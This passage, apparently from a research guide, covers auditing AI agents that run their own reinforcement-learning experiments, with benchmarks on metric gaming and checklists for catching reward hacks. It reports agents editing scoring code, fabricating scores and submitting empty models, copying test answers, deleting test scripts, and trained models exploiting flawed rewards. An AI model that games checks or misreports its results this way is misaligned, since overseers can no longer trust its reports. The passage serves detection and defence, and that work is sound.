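Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested an auditor in a different kind of search. Their agents wrote programs to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The auditor, a second agent running on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, read each program and excluded any that exploited the scoring code. When the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the auditor excluded 7.8% of them, or 16.6% when the search agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the same model the auditor ran on, wrote the programs, the auditor excluded none.

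That last result could mean that the weaker model never cheated or that it failed to recognize its own cheating. The runs without an auditor point to the first explanation. In those runs, the weaker model never reported a score above 2.636, which is about as high as anyone has reached honestly. The stronger model reported scores above ten billion. Such scores are impossible, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to

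$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

The auditor did not clearly improve the search. In the runs without an auditor, Ishibashi and colleagues ignored scores above 3, and the stronger model's best remaining result was 2.63599. With the auditor, its best was 2.63599 without the database and 2.63110 with it. For this task, a one-line check for scores above 3 served the same purpose as the auditor without the expense of running a second agent. But the check would not have caught a program that falsely reported a score of 2.7, and most training runs have no such obvious upper limit. The experiment covered a single task with two runs per condition and involved no reinforcement learning.

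HackBench, the part of *Aligning Autoresearch* that deals with cheating, measures how well an auditor can read a whole research record and list the commands that are part of a hack. Its 169 records come from agents running on GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, which worked on 13 machine learning tasks using only a command line. The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of its commands is part of a hack.

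| Auditor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Precision is the share of flagged commands that were part of a hack, and recall is the share of hacking commands that the auditor flagged. F1 combines the two. Li, Jin and colleagues computed all three for each record and then averaged each one across records. On average, even the best auditor missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in a record.

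The benchmark's scoring is too strict in one way. Someone deciding whether to believe a run mainly needs to know whether something is wrong, and an auditor that flags the command next to the offending one still shows them where to look. If a record contains one hacking command and the auditor flags it along with one innocent command, F1 is only 67%, even though the auditor found the hack.

In other ways, HackBench may overstate auditors' abilities. Every record contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest experimenter. This matters when most runs are honest. Suppose 14 of 100 runs are contaminated, about the rate at which the PostTrainBench judge flagged Opus 4.6, and an auditor catches 70% of these and flags 10% of the honest runs. It will raise about 10 correct alarms and 9 false ones. A person who reads only the 19 flagged runs saves a lot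 of time, but a program that automatically rejects them throws out nearly as many honest runs as contaminated ones.

Most of the hacks were also artificial. Li, Jin and colleagues found only 41 records with natural hacks, because agents rarely cheated when told not to, and then only in a few ways. GLM-5.2 created the other 128 by inserting hacking commands into an agent's record and changing the later outputs to match. It still came last of the eight models tested as auditors, so a model that can write hacks is not necessarily good at spotting them. To find the natural hacks, people checked only the records that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged as candidates, so the benchmark is missing any natural hack too subtle for that model to detect.

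Several kinds of hack in HackBench could easily occur in a small reinforcement learning run. One agent reported its best checkpoint when the task required the final one, and another edited the scoring code to keep the best random seed's score instead of the average. Either change takes a single line and looks routine to an auditor who doesn't know what the task required.

An auditor is also less useful if the experimenter can keep resubmitting until the auditor approves. The experimenter may then learn to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem, much as the trained model can learn to pass a faulty verifier. The auditor should at least see the rejected versions along with the latest one.

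### Leaving the measure and the verdict to people

The strongest argument for keeping people in charge is that whether an agent cheated depends on what somebody wanted, and often can't be determined from the code alone. Li, Jin and colleagues describe work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some agents froze the weights or stopped training as soon as the model reached the target loss. METR needed the person who maintains the contest to say which gains were legitimate.

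People also seem to be better than agents at deciding what to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues varied how much a person told Muse Spark 1.1 before it built a benchmark. When Muse Spark worked alone and chose its own topic, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the resulting benchmark, which left hardly any room to distinguish a good model from an excellent one. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, the score was 83.1 when Muse Spark had a one-sentence brief and 65.9 when it had detailed instructions and hand-picked source material.

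A harder benchmark is not always better, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The run without guidance is a poor baseline because it was a single run on a different topic. The gap between the brief and the detailed instructions is more informative because the topic was the same. It suggests that an agent left to write its own evaluation, as Codex did in the star-counting case, may write one too easy to show whether training helped.

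Yet people make mistakes about these runs too. In the run about made-up concepts, the researcher had missed all three kinds of misbehaviour that the check-ins found. In the repeat of the blog-post task, the researcher had dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins found stretches of real work. In the backdoor task, people chose the metric that saturated, and the agents replaced it with a better one. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on, because they were full of abbreviations for experiments that only the agents had followed. Few people will read a million characters of such descriptions for every run.

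A fixed measure is also not enough if the agent running the experiment can access the test questions. People had chosen the PostTrainBench tests, but the questions were available online, and agents trained on them. Chen and colleagues avoided this in the Anthropic study by giving the agents no access to any test examples. An agent can still overfit to a hidden test if it sees repeated scores, but it cannot copy the questions.

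The evidence on metric gaming supports dividing the work between people and a separate model. People should decide what counts as success and keep the test questions where the agent running the experiments can't access them, which they need to do only once per project. The separate model can then read every log, which no person has time to do. People can read the runs it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses. Self-audit is still worth having because it takes little effort and agents often admit to what they have done, but a clean self-report should carry little weight when the agent has a stake in the score.

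### When the trained model is the one cheating

An honest agent can still report a gain that does not exist. If the model it trained has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, the training curve looks excellent, and the agent may believe it. Rules against training on test data don't prevent this, and an auditor that reads the agent's commands may find nothing wrong with them.

*In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, which compared answer extractors on a small testbed, points out that most public GRPO code uses the same function as the reward, the evaluation metric and the answer extractor. An agent that copies this code is likely to misjudge its run, because it has no second number to check the reward against.

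PostTrainBench is poorly suited to finding this failure because agents could run the official evaluation during the session, and that evaluation was separate from the rewards they wrote for GRPO. A model that had learned to exploit its reward would usually have had a disappointing benchmark score, which would have given the agent good reason to try something else.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models can recognize reward hacks when they read rollouts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 517 coding sessions, of which 249 were honest and the rest contained reward hacks, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is the average of the F1 for hacked sessions and the F1 for honest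 ones, so tossing a coin on an even mixture would give about 50%.

Comparing rollouts suits GRPO well because it already produces several for each prompt. Deshpande and colleagues also found that detection improved when more of the sessions in a batch were honest, which suggests that a hack is easiest to find while it is still rare. Once nearly every rollout in a group contains the hack, the auditor would need rollouts from the untrained model for contrast. Models had more trouble detecting hacks that depend on what the code is meant to do than those visible in its form, while people detected both kinds well. The sessions were invented and involved a coding assistant, though, so a small model's rollouts may look quite different.

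In *Steering RL Training*, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged real rollouts from the model that learned to replace its tests, and it was right only about half the time. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Haiku also judged rollouts one at a time as they came in, whereas an experimenter can look at the whole run, search the rollouts for a suspicious function name, and rerun a solution with the original tests.

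There is fair evidence that models can recognize some hacks when asked to look, and that they miss many. There is much less evidence about what an experimenter does without being asked. It may never open the rollouts, open them and see nothing odd, or recognize the hack and report the gain anyway. Neither HackBench nor PostTrainBench can separate these cases, because both concern what the experimenter did, not what its trained model learned.

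### Measuring how often experimenters miss a hack

A direct test would give agents an ordinary assignment, such as training a one-billion-parameter model with a supplied reward function and reporting how much the model improved at the task. The reward would be sound in half the sessions and, in the other half, have a flaw that the model is known to exploit within the length of the run. The researchers would measure the true improvement with a secure verifier that they withhold from the agents. Some of the flaws should be ones that models have learned to exploit in earlier experiments, such as a planted word, a loose answer extractor or tests that the model can overwrite.

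A few more sessions should contain a flaw in the code that the model does not exploit before the run ends. An agent that reports a hack in one of these sessions has noticed the flaw without checking whether the model learned to exploit it.

Half the agents would receive instructions on auditing the run and half would not. Within each group, half would be told that their rating depended on the size of the reported gain, and the rest that it depended only on the report's accuracy. Afterwards, a fresh session of the same model, a different model and a person given an hour would each audit the saved sessions without being told which rewards were flawed.

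The main result would be how often each report agrees with the secure verifier, counted separately for flawed and sound rewards so that an auditor cannot score well by calling every reward flawed. The logs would then show why a report was wrong. If the agent never opened a rollout, better instructions might be enough. If it read rollouts that contained the hack and didn't notice it, a better auditor is needed. If it described the hack in its reasoning but left it out of the report, the experimenter should not write the report alone.

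The study needs about 80 flawed sessions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 80%. Adding an equal number of sound sessions brings the total for the four conditions to 640. At Prime Intellect's price of $0.64 for a run of 100 steps, the training would cost about $410 if each session needed only one run. The agents' fees would be higher, at about $3,000 if each session cost $4.62, as did the nine-hour Claude Opus 4.5 session that Rank and colleagues print. The human audits would cost the most, but people could read just a random quarter of the sessions, which would take 160 hours.

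## Checks for an agent that runs its own experiments

Nobody has measured how often experimenters miss a hack, so a person who delegates a run should list the checks in the instructions and say when to do each one. Most checks take seconds or a few hundred rollouts. Only the repeats and control runs at the end use as much compute as the training.

The AWS guide *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* puts the evaluation and a baseline measurement before the reward function. This order also matters because an experimenter that starts with the reward tends to reuse the reward code for the evaluation.

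### Fix the measure first

The held-out metric should measure the final result the user wants, even if the reward gives partial credit. AWS trained agents on SOP-Bench, which tests how well agents follow business procedures and counts an answer only if every field is right. In one run, the reward function also accepted answers wrapped in a tag that the benchmark does not read. The model stopped using the required tag, and its reward rose while its score on the external evaluation fell. If the evaluation had used the reward function's code, its score would have risen too.

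AWS also recommends using the same scoring rule for training and evaluation unless there is a concrete reason not to. The two pieces of advice are compatible if both programs apply the same definition of success but the experimenter writes them separately and runs them on different problems. A bug in one program then shows up as a disagreement between them, though a mistake in the shared definition does not.

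A validation reward uses new prompts but the run's own reward function, as in AWS's evaluation service, so it is not a held-out metric. It detects memorization of the training prompts, but a trick that exploits a verifier on one set of problems will usually work on another. AWS points this out in its guide, yet also treats a rising training reward with a flat validation reward as the sign of a hack. That sign is reliable only if code independent of the reward function scores the validation answers.

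The experimenter needs three sets of problems: one for training, a development set for comparing runs, and a final test. It should not be able to read the final test or change the code that scores it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much such barriers help. It tested 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as building a data pipeline or speeding up a program, in an environment that left some shortcuts open. The models were not being trained, so their behavior was closer to metric gaming than to reward hacking. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the classifier. The model then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty model file.

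In the ordinary setup, the grading scripts and some of their data sat next to the task files, as they do in many public benchmarks. Thaman added four protections, first one at a time and then together.

| Protection | Share of attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| none | 6.5% |
| random file names or codes that must carry through every step | 5.2% |
| proof that each step really ran | 4.4% |
| no grading data among the task files | 4.1% |
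| grader outside the sandbox, strict parsing, protected files | 3.8% |
| all four | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections did not interfere with honest work. If each protection had removed the same share of exploits in combination as it did alone, about 1.3% would have remained, so they worked slightly better together. The agents probably did not become more honest, since an agent can't copy from a file that is no longer there, but removing the opportunity to cheat is enough to protect a metric.

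On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, all 13 models exploited more often. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%. The second change could be chance, but the same direction in 13 models almost certainly isn't. An experimenter whose runs keep failing is in the harder situation. (The newest models in the study were from the Claude 4.5 series, so the rates for current agents may differ.)

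A person has to set up these barriers only once per project, but they do not help if the metric measures the wrong thing.

### Try to cheat the reward by hand

Before any training, the experimenter should write about a dozen answers itself and run the reward function on them.

| Hand-made answer | Correct reward | What a wrong reward reveals |
|---|---|---|
| nothing at all | 0 | tests that pass when there is nothing to check |
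| the same number for every problem | near 0 on average | one answer is very common in the data |
| a copy of the prompt | near 0 on average | the extractor reads the question or an example in it |
| the right answer as "1,250", "$1250" or "1250.00" | full | the parser is too strict |
| every whole number from 0 to 100 | 0 | the extractor accepts a number from anywhere |
| a correct solution cut off before the answer | 0 | the reward pays for something other than the answer |

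Each of these should run on the whole training set instead of one problem, which still takes only seconds with a simple verifier. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* (RFT is reinforcement fine-tuning) recommends testing the reward on known good and bad examples when rewards fail to improve, but by then the experimenter has already used compute on a run.

This check misses any exploit that the experimenter doesn't think of. The experimenter may find more by giving a fresh session of the same model only the reward code and asking it to earn full reward without solving anything. The experimenter should add any new hack found in a later run to the list, and rerun the list after every change to the reward.

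### Eight questions about the reward

A reward can be badly designed even if its code has no bugs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks that can mostly be done by hand with some arithmetic. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to ask in a small language-model run |
|---|---|
| unsafe shaping | Does any part of the reward pay for how the model works instead of what it achieves? |
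| order of preference | If everyone prefers one answer to another, does it also earn more? |
| tolerance of risk | How likely must a guess be right before it beats giving no answer? |
| learnable loopholes | Does a bad habit of the trained model earn more than the same answer without it? |
| missing attributes | Does the user care about something that the reward ignores? |
| redundant attributes | Do two parts of the reward pay for the same thing? |
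| trial-and-error design | Did someone adjust the reward until the model did well? |
| incomplete description | Could a stranger rebuild the reward, the limits and the stopping rule from the report? |

The second check is a quick comparison of the total rewards for a bad outcome and a better one. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate the totals, seven gave the crash the higher one. For word problems, the equivalent is to compare a wrong one-line guess in the right format with a careful solution that runs out of tokens.

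The third check puts a number on how much risk the reward encourages. Let a correct answer earn $c$, a wrong one $w$ and no answer $n$. Guessing and not answering earn the same on average when the chance of being right is

$$p = \frac{n - w}{c - w}$$

With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, $p$ is zero, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it scores −4, only when it is more than 80% sure. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can shift these thresholds. For the driving rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the number of kilometres per collision at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Even under the most cautious reward, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

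The fourth check needs a trained model, so it has to wait until after the first run. Most experimenters routinely change the reward after watching the model. Under the seventh check, Knox and colleagues allow this only if the change makes the reward measure the task better, or if it affects only a bonus kept separate from the true reward. The log should therefore give the reason for every revision, so that a reader can tell a repair ("accepted right answers with commas") from tuning ("raised the format weight because accuracy looked better").

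All eight checks together take a few minutes, but they can't predict which of the flaws the model will find.

### Measure the starting model

Next, the experimenter samples eight answers to each of about 50 training prompts. These 400 rollouts serve several purposes.

Scoring the starting model's answers with two or three extractors needs no further generation. If the model gets 14% with a strict extractor and 33% with a looser but accurate one, much of any later gain under the strict extractor could come from formatting, as it did in the testbed's extractor comparison. The experimenter should save these answers so that it can rescore them if it later changes the extractor.

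The same rollouts give the success rate and the share of uniform groups, which the experimenter should count directly because real prompts differ in difficulty. AWS advises considering supervised fine-tuning first if fewer than 5% of examples earn a positive reward, and simplifying the task if the starting model scores zero. If 400 independent rollouts produced no success, the true rate would be below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but eight rollouts on the same prompt are not independent, so the actual upper bound is higher. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* also suggests measuring the share of prompts that the model solves at least once in a full group. If this share is very high, most prompts are probably too easy, and if it is very low, most groups will give no learning signal.

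AWS recommends raising the token limit if more than 5% of rollouts hit it, because the model otherwise loses reward for solutions it couldn't finish. It also recommends running the evaluation on a much stronger model. If that model fails too, the problems or their answer key may be broken. These checks don't predict how the success rate will change once training starts.

### Watch more than the reward

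During the run, the experimenter should log several quantities beside the average reward.

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| each part of the reward | one part rises while the others stall | the model is collecting the easy part |
| held-out metric | flat while the reward rises | a hack, or memorized training problems |
| answer length | sudden change, or many answers at the limit | padding, or answers cut off |
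| different answers per group | falls towards one | the model has settled on a stock reply |
| reward variance within groups | close to zero | nothing left to learn from |
| errors in the reward code | a growing share | zeros that have nothing to do with the answers |

Within-group variance can also peak as a hack takes over, as Prime Intellect found with its planted word. Most of these numbers can be computed from the rollouts, but the held-out metric requires the model to write extra answers. In a run with 128 rollouts per step, testing 200 problems every ten steps (AWS's default interval) adds about 16% to the total number of answers.

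The most useful rule is to stop when the reward rises and the held-out metric doesn't. But a score on 200 problems is too noisy to compare from one evaluation to the next, though using the same problems each time removes some of the noise. The experimenter should write the rule down before training. For example, the run might stop if the reward has risen by 0.1 and the average of the last three held-out scores is less than two points above the baseline. This rule will sometimes stop a run that is learning slowly without reward hacking, so the experimenter should read rollouts after a stop and can then resume.

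In another of AWS's runs, the reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5 while the validation reward fell. The rollouts showed why, which no curve could have done. The worked example in the prompt used the wrong tag and left out a field that the answer key required.

The agent should read rollouts at fixed steps, such as 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100, even if nothing looks wrong. Twenty random rollouts have an 88% chance of including a hack that occurs in one rollout in ten, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in one in a hundred. Rollouts on which the reward function and the independent scorer disagree are much more likely to contain hacks. The agent should still read a few random ones, in case both scorers miss the same hack.

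### Tests, judges and edited files

If the trained model writes programs, the experimenter can automate part of the search for hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways to do this. The researchers gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could see and edit the test script and most of the test cases. The researchers held out 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. People then reviewed what the three methods had flagged.

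| Method | What it caught | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| held-out tests | flagged 14 programs, of which 7 were hacks and 3 were partial solutions | the other 4 were honest programs; 3 partial solutions passed every test |
| detecting edits to test files | Gemini changed the script once and deleted it several times | Gemini's program was correct each time; blind to copied answers |
| GPT-5 as judge of the finished program | every known hack on problems with sound tests | flagged 1 honest program there; missed 2 hacks on problems with faulty tests |

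A partial solution here is a program that takes a shortcut, such as trying every possibility for small inputs and always printing 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these as misbehaviour but not as hacks. Held-out tests can also miss copied answers. Some programs contained them yet failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to programs that pass every visible test will miss them.

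The judge looks best, but its score is based on only 12 hacks from Codex and Claude Code. Since people mostly reviewed flagged programs, a hack that got past all three methods would probably not have counted as a miss. The judge's task was also easy, because its input was only a problem statement and one short program. Auditors of long research records missed far more. An experimenter that wants to use a judge should first test it on about 20 rollouts that it already knows do or don't contain hacks. Held-out tests are cheaper, and a prompt injection in the program can't change their results.

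Faulty tests had the largest effect. On the nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected some valid answers, the three agents copied in answers 44%, 33% and 22% of the time, compared with 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% on the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A verifier that rejects correct answers can therefore encourage hacking as well as slow training, because a hack may be the only way left to earn the reward.

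### How much of a gain is luck

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 50% on 200 problems, this is 3.5 points. Two runs that are really equally good will often differ by five points.

Choosing the best of many runs makes the problem worse, because the highest score tends to overstate that run's true accuracy. The next table assumes that every run has a true accuracy of 50% and that the runs' scores on 200 problems vary independently.

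| Runs compared | Expected lead of the best over the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points |
| 10 | 5 points |
| 20 | 7 points |
| 66 | 8 points |

An agent running 12 experiments an hour, the rate in Karpathy's project, completes 66 in five and a half hours. It could then report an eight-point gain from a series of changes that had no effect.

The true figure is usually somewhat lower, because runs from the same starting model tend to solve the same problems. If 100 of the 200 problems have the same result in every run and each of the rest has a 50% chance of being solved, the standard deviation between runs falls to 2.5 points. The expected lead of the best of 66 runs then falls to about six points, which is still larger than many reported improvements.

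The remedy is a single final test on problems that played no part in choosing the run. With a thousand problems, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. If the experimenter changes something after seeing the result and tests again on the same problems, they become a second development set. The final test can include several models at once, as long as the experimenter doesn't use the results to choose among them.

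A large final test measures one set of weights precisely but does not show whether the method would work again. To check that, the experimenter has to train again with new random seeds and exclude the originally selected run from the results. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±7.5 points with three seeds and ±3.7 with five, so the two extra runs are well worth paying for when each costs a dollar.

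The report should list every run, including those that crashed or that the experimenter stopped, and every version of the reward. A reader who knows that a result is the best of 66 can discount it. The list should come from the program that launches the runs, because an experimenter that writes it from memory may leave out the failures. Even with a complete list, a reader can't work out exactly how much of the gain is luck, so the list doesn't replace the final test.

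### Random rewards as a control

A gain that survives new seeds and a final test may still have little to do with the reward. The best-known evidence is "Spurious Rewards" (2025). According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Someone who had run only the experiment with correct rewards would have credited the verifier with the whole gain, although random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, produced nearly three quarters as much.

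This is surprising because, if rewards are random, every rollout's advantage is zero on average and the updates should cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for it.

One is clipping, a rule in GRPO and PPO that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. The upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% never does, because its limit would be 108%. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already does most often. In Qwen's case, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

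Another explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. Many of the problems were probably already in Qwen's training data, and reinforcement learning may only have made it better at recalling them. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards whether or not they are contaminated. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains in non-Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability across tokens.

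*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem before the random tokens greatly changed the model's final accuracy. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

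These studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules, so the dispute remains open. The original gains were also narrow. They mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

An agent can use the control without settling the dispute. It computes the real rewards, then shuffles them among the rollouts in each group. Each group keeps the same set of advantage values, but they no longer depend on which answers were right. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts and the number of steps and seeds. The difference in gain between the real and shuffled runs is the part that came from the information in the reward.

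Training a control model on shuffled rewards doubles the compute needed for the final runs. The control is worth running to support a claim that a certain reward teaches arithmetic, but it is unnecessary if the user only wants a better model. It can't detect reward hacking, since a model that exploits a flaw in the reward will also get a higher reward than one trained on shuffled rewards.

It doesn't rule out contamination either. *Checking the Checkers* warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. The final test should therefore use problems the model cannot have seen, such as ones published after its release or generated from new templates. Generated problems are often too easy and sometimes have wrong answers, so someone should solve a sample by hand.

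### An invented run from start to finish

This run and its figures are invented. A user asks an agent whether GRPO can improve the arithmetic of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and asks for a report either way. A colleague writes a program that generates 1,000 new word problems. The colleague solves 50 by hand to check the answers, and stores the whole set under an account the agent can't open. The agent sets aside 200 other problems for development and writes an independent scorer that compares the last number in each of the model's answers with the solution.

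The agent's first reward function requires an exact text match. The agent tests it on the hand-made answers and finds that it rejects "18.00" when the solution is 18, so it changes the rule to accept any answer whose last number contains the solution. It then tests the new rule by submitting a list of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 on one problem, whose solution is 18. The list gets no reward because its last number, "100", does not contain "18", and the agent moves on. The same list would have received full reward on a problem whose solution is 10, because "100" contains "10".

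After the sanity checks, the agent drops the draft reward's 0.1 bonus for putting the answer in tags, which rewarded formatting rather than correctness. An outcome-only reward has plenty of signal without it, since the model succeeds in 32% of 400 trial rollouts and only 14 of the 50 groups are uniform. The starting model scores 33% on the development set.

The first run uses 16 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and the stopping rule given earlier.

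| Step | Mean reward | Development accuracy | Average digits in the last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 33.0% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 34.5% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 35.0% | 5 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 33.5% | 14 |

At step 30, the reward has risen by 0.24, but the last three development scores average 34.3%, only 1.3 points above the baseline, so the run stops. The agent opens 20 rollouts on which the two scorers disagree. Most end in a number like 1020304050607080, which contains the answers to many problems. The agent changes the reward to compare numerical values, adds the long number to its list of known cheats, and runs the whole list against every training problem.

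The agent then does eight full runs of 100 steps, with different learning rates and group sizes. The best reaches 49% on the development set. If all eight were equally good, luck alone could put the best about five points above the rest, so the agent repeats the best run's settings with three new seeds. These runs score 44%, 46.5% and 48%. The agent also trains three models on shuffled rewards. It then gives all six models to the colleague, who tests them and the starting model on the 1,000 new problems in one sitting.

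| Model | Accuracy on the final test |
|---|---|
| starting model | 31.8% |
| shuffled rewards, three seeds | 35.2%, 35.9%, 36.9% |
| real rewards, three seeds | 42.1%, 43.9%, 44.6% |

The average gain is 11.7 points with real rewards and 4.2 points with shuffled rewards. The difference of 7.5 points, give or take about 2.5 for variation between seeds, comes from the information in the reward. The agent reports these numbers along with all 15 runs (including the stopped one), every version of the reward, and the reason for each change.

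The repeats and controls took six of the 15 runs. At Prime Intellect's price of $0.64 per 100 steps, they would have cost about $4, or somewhat more for a larger model with longer answers. Without these runs and the final test, the agent would have reported its best development score, a gain of 16 points, and attributed the whole gain to the reward.
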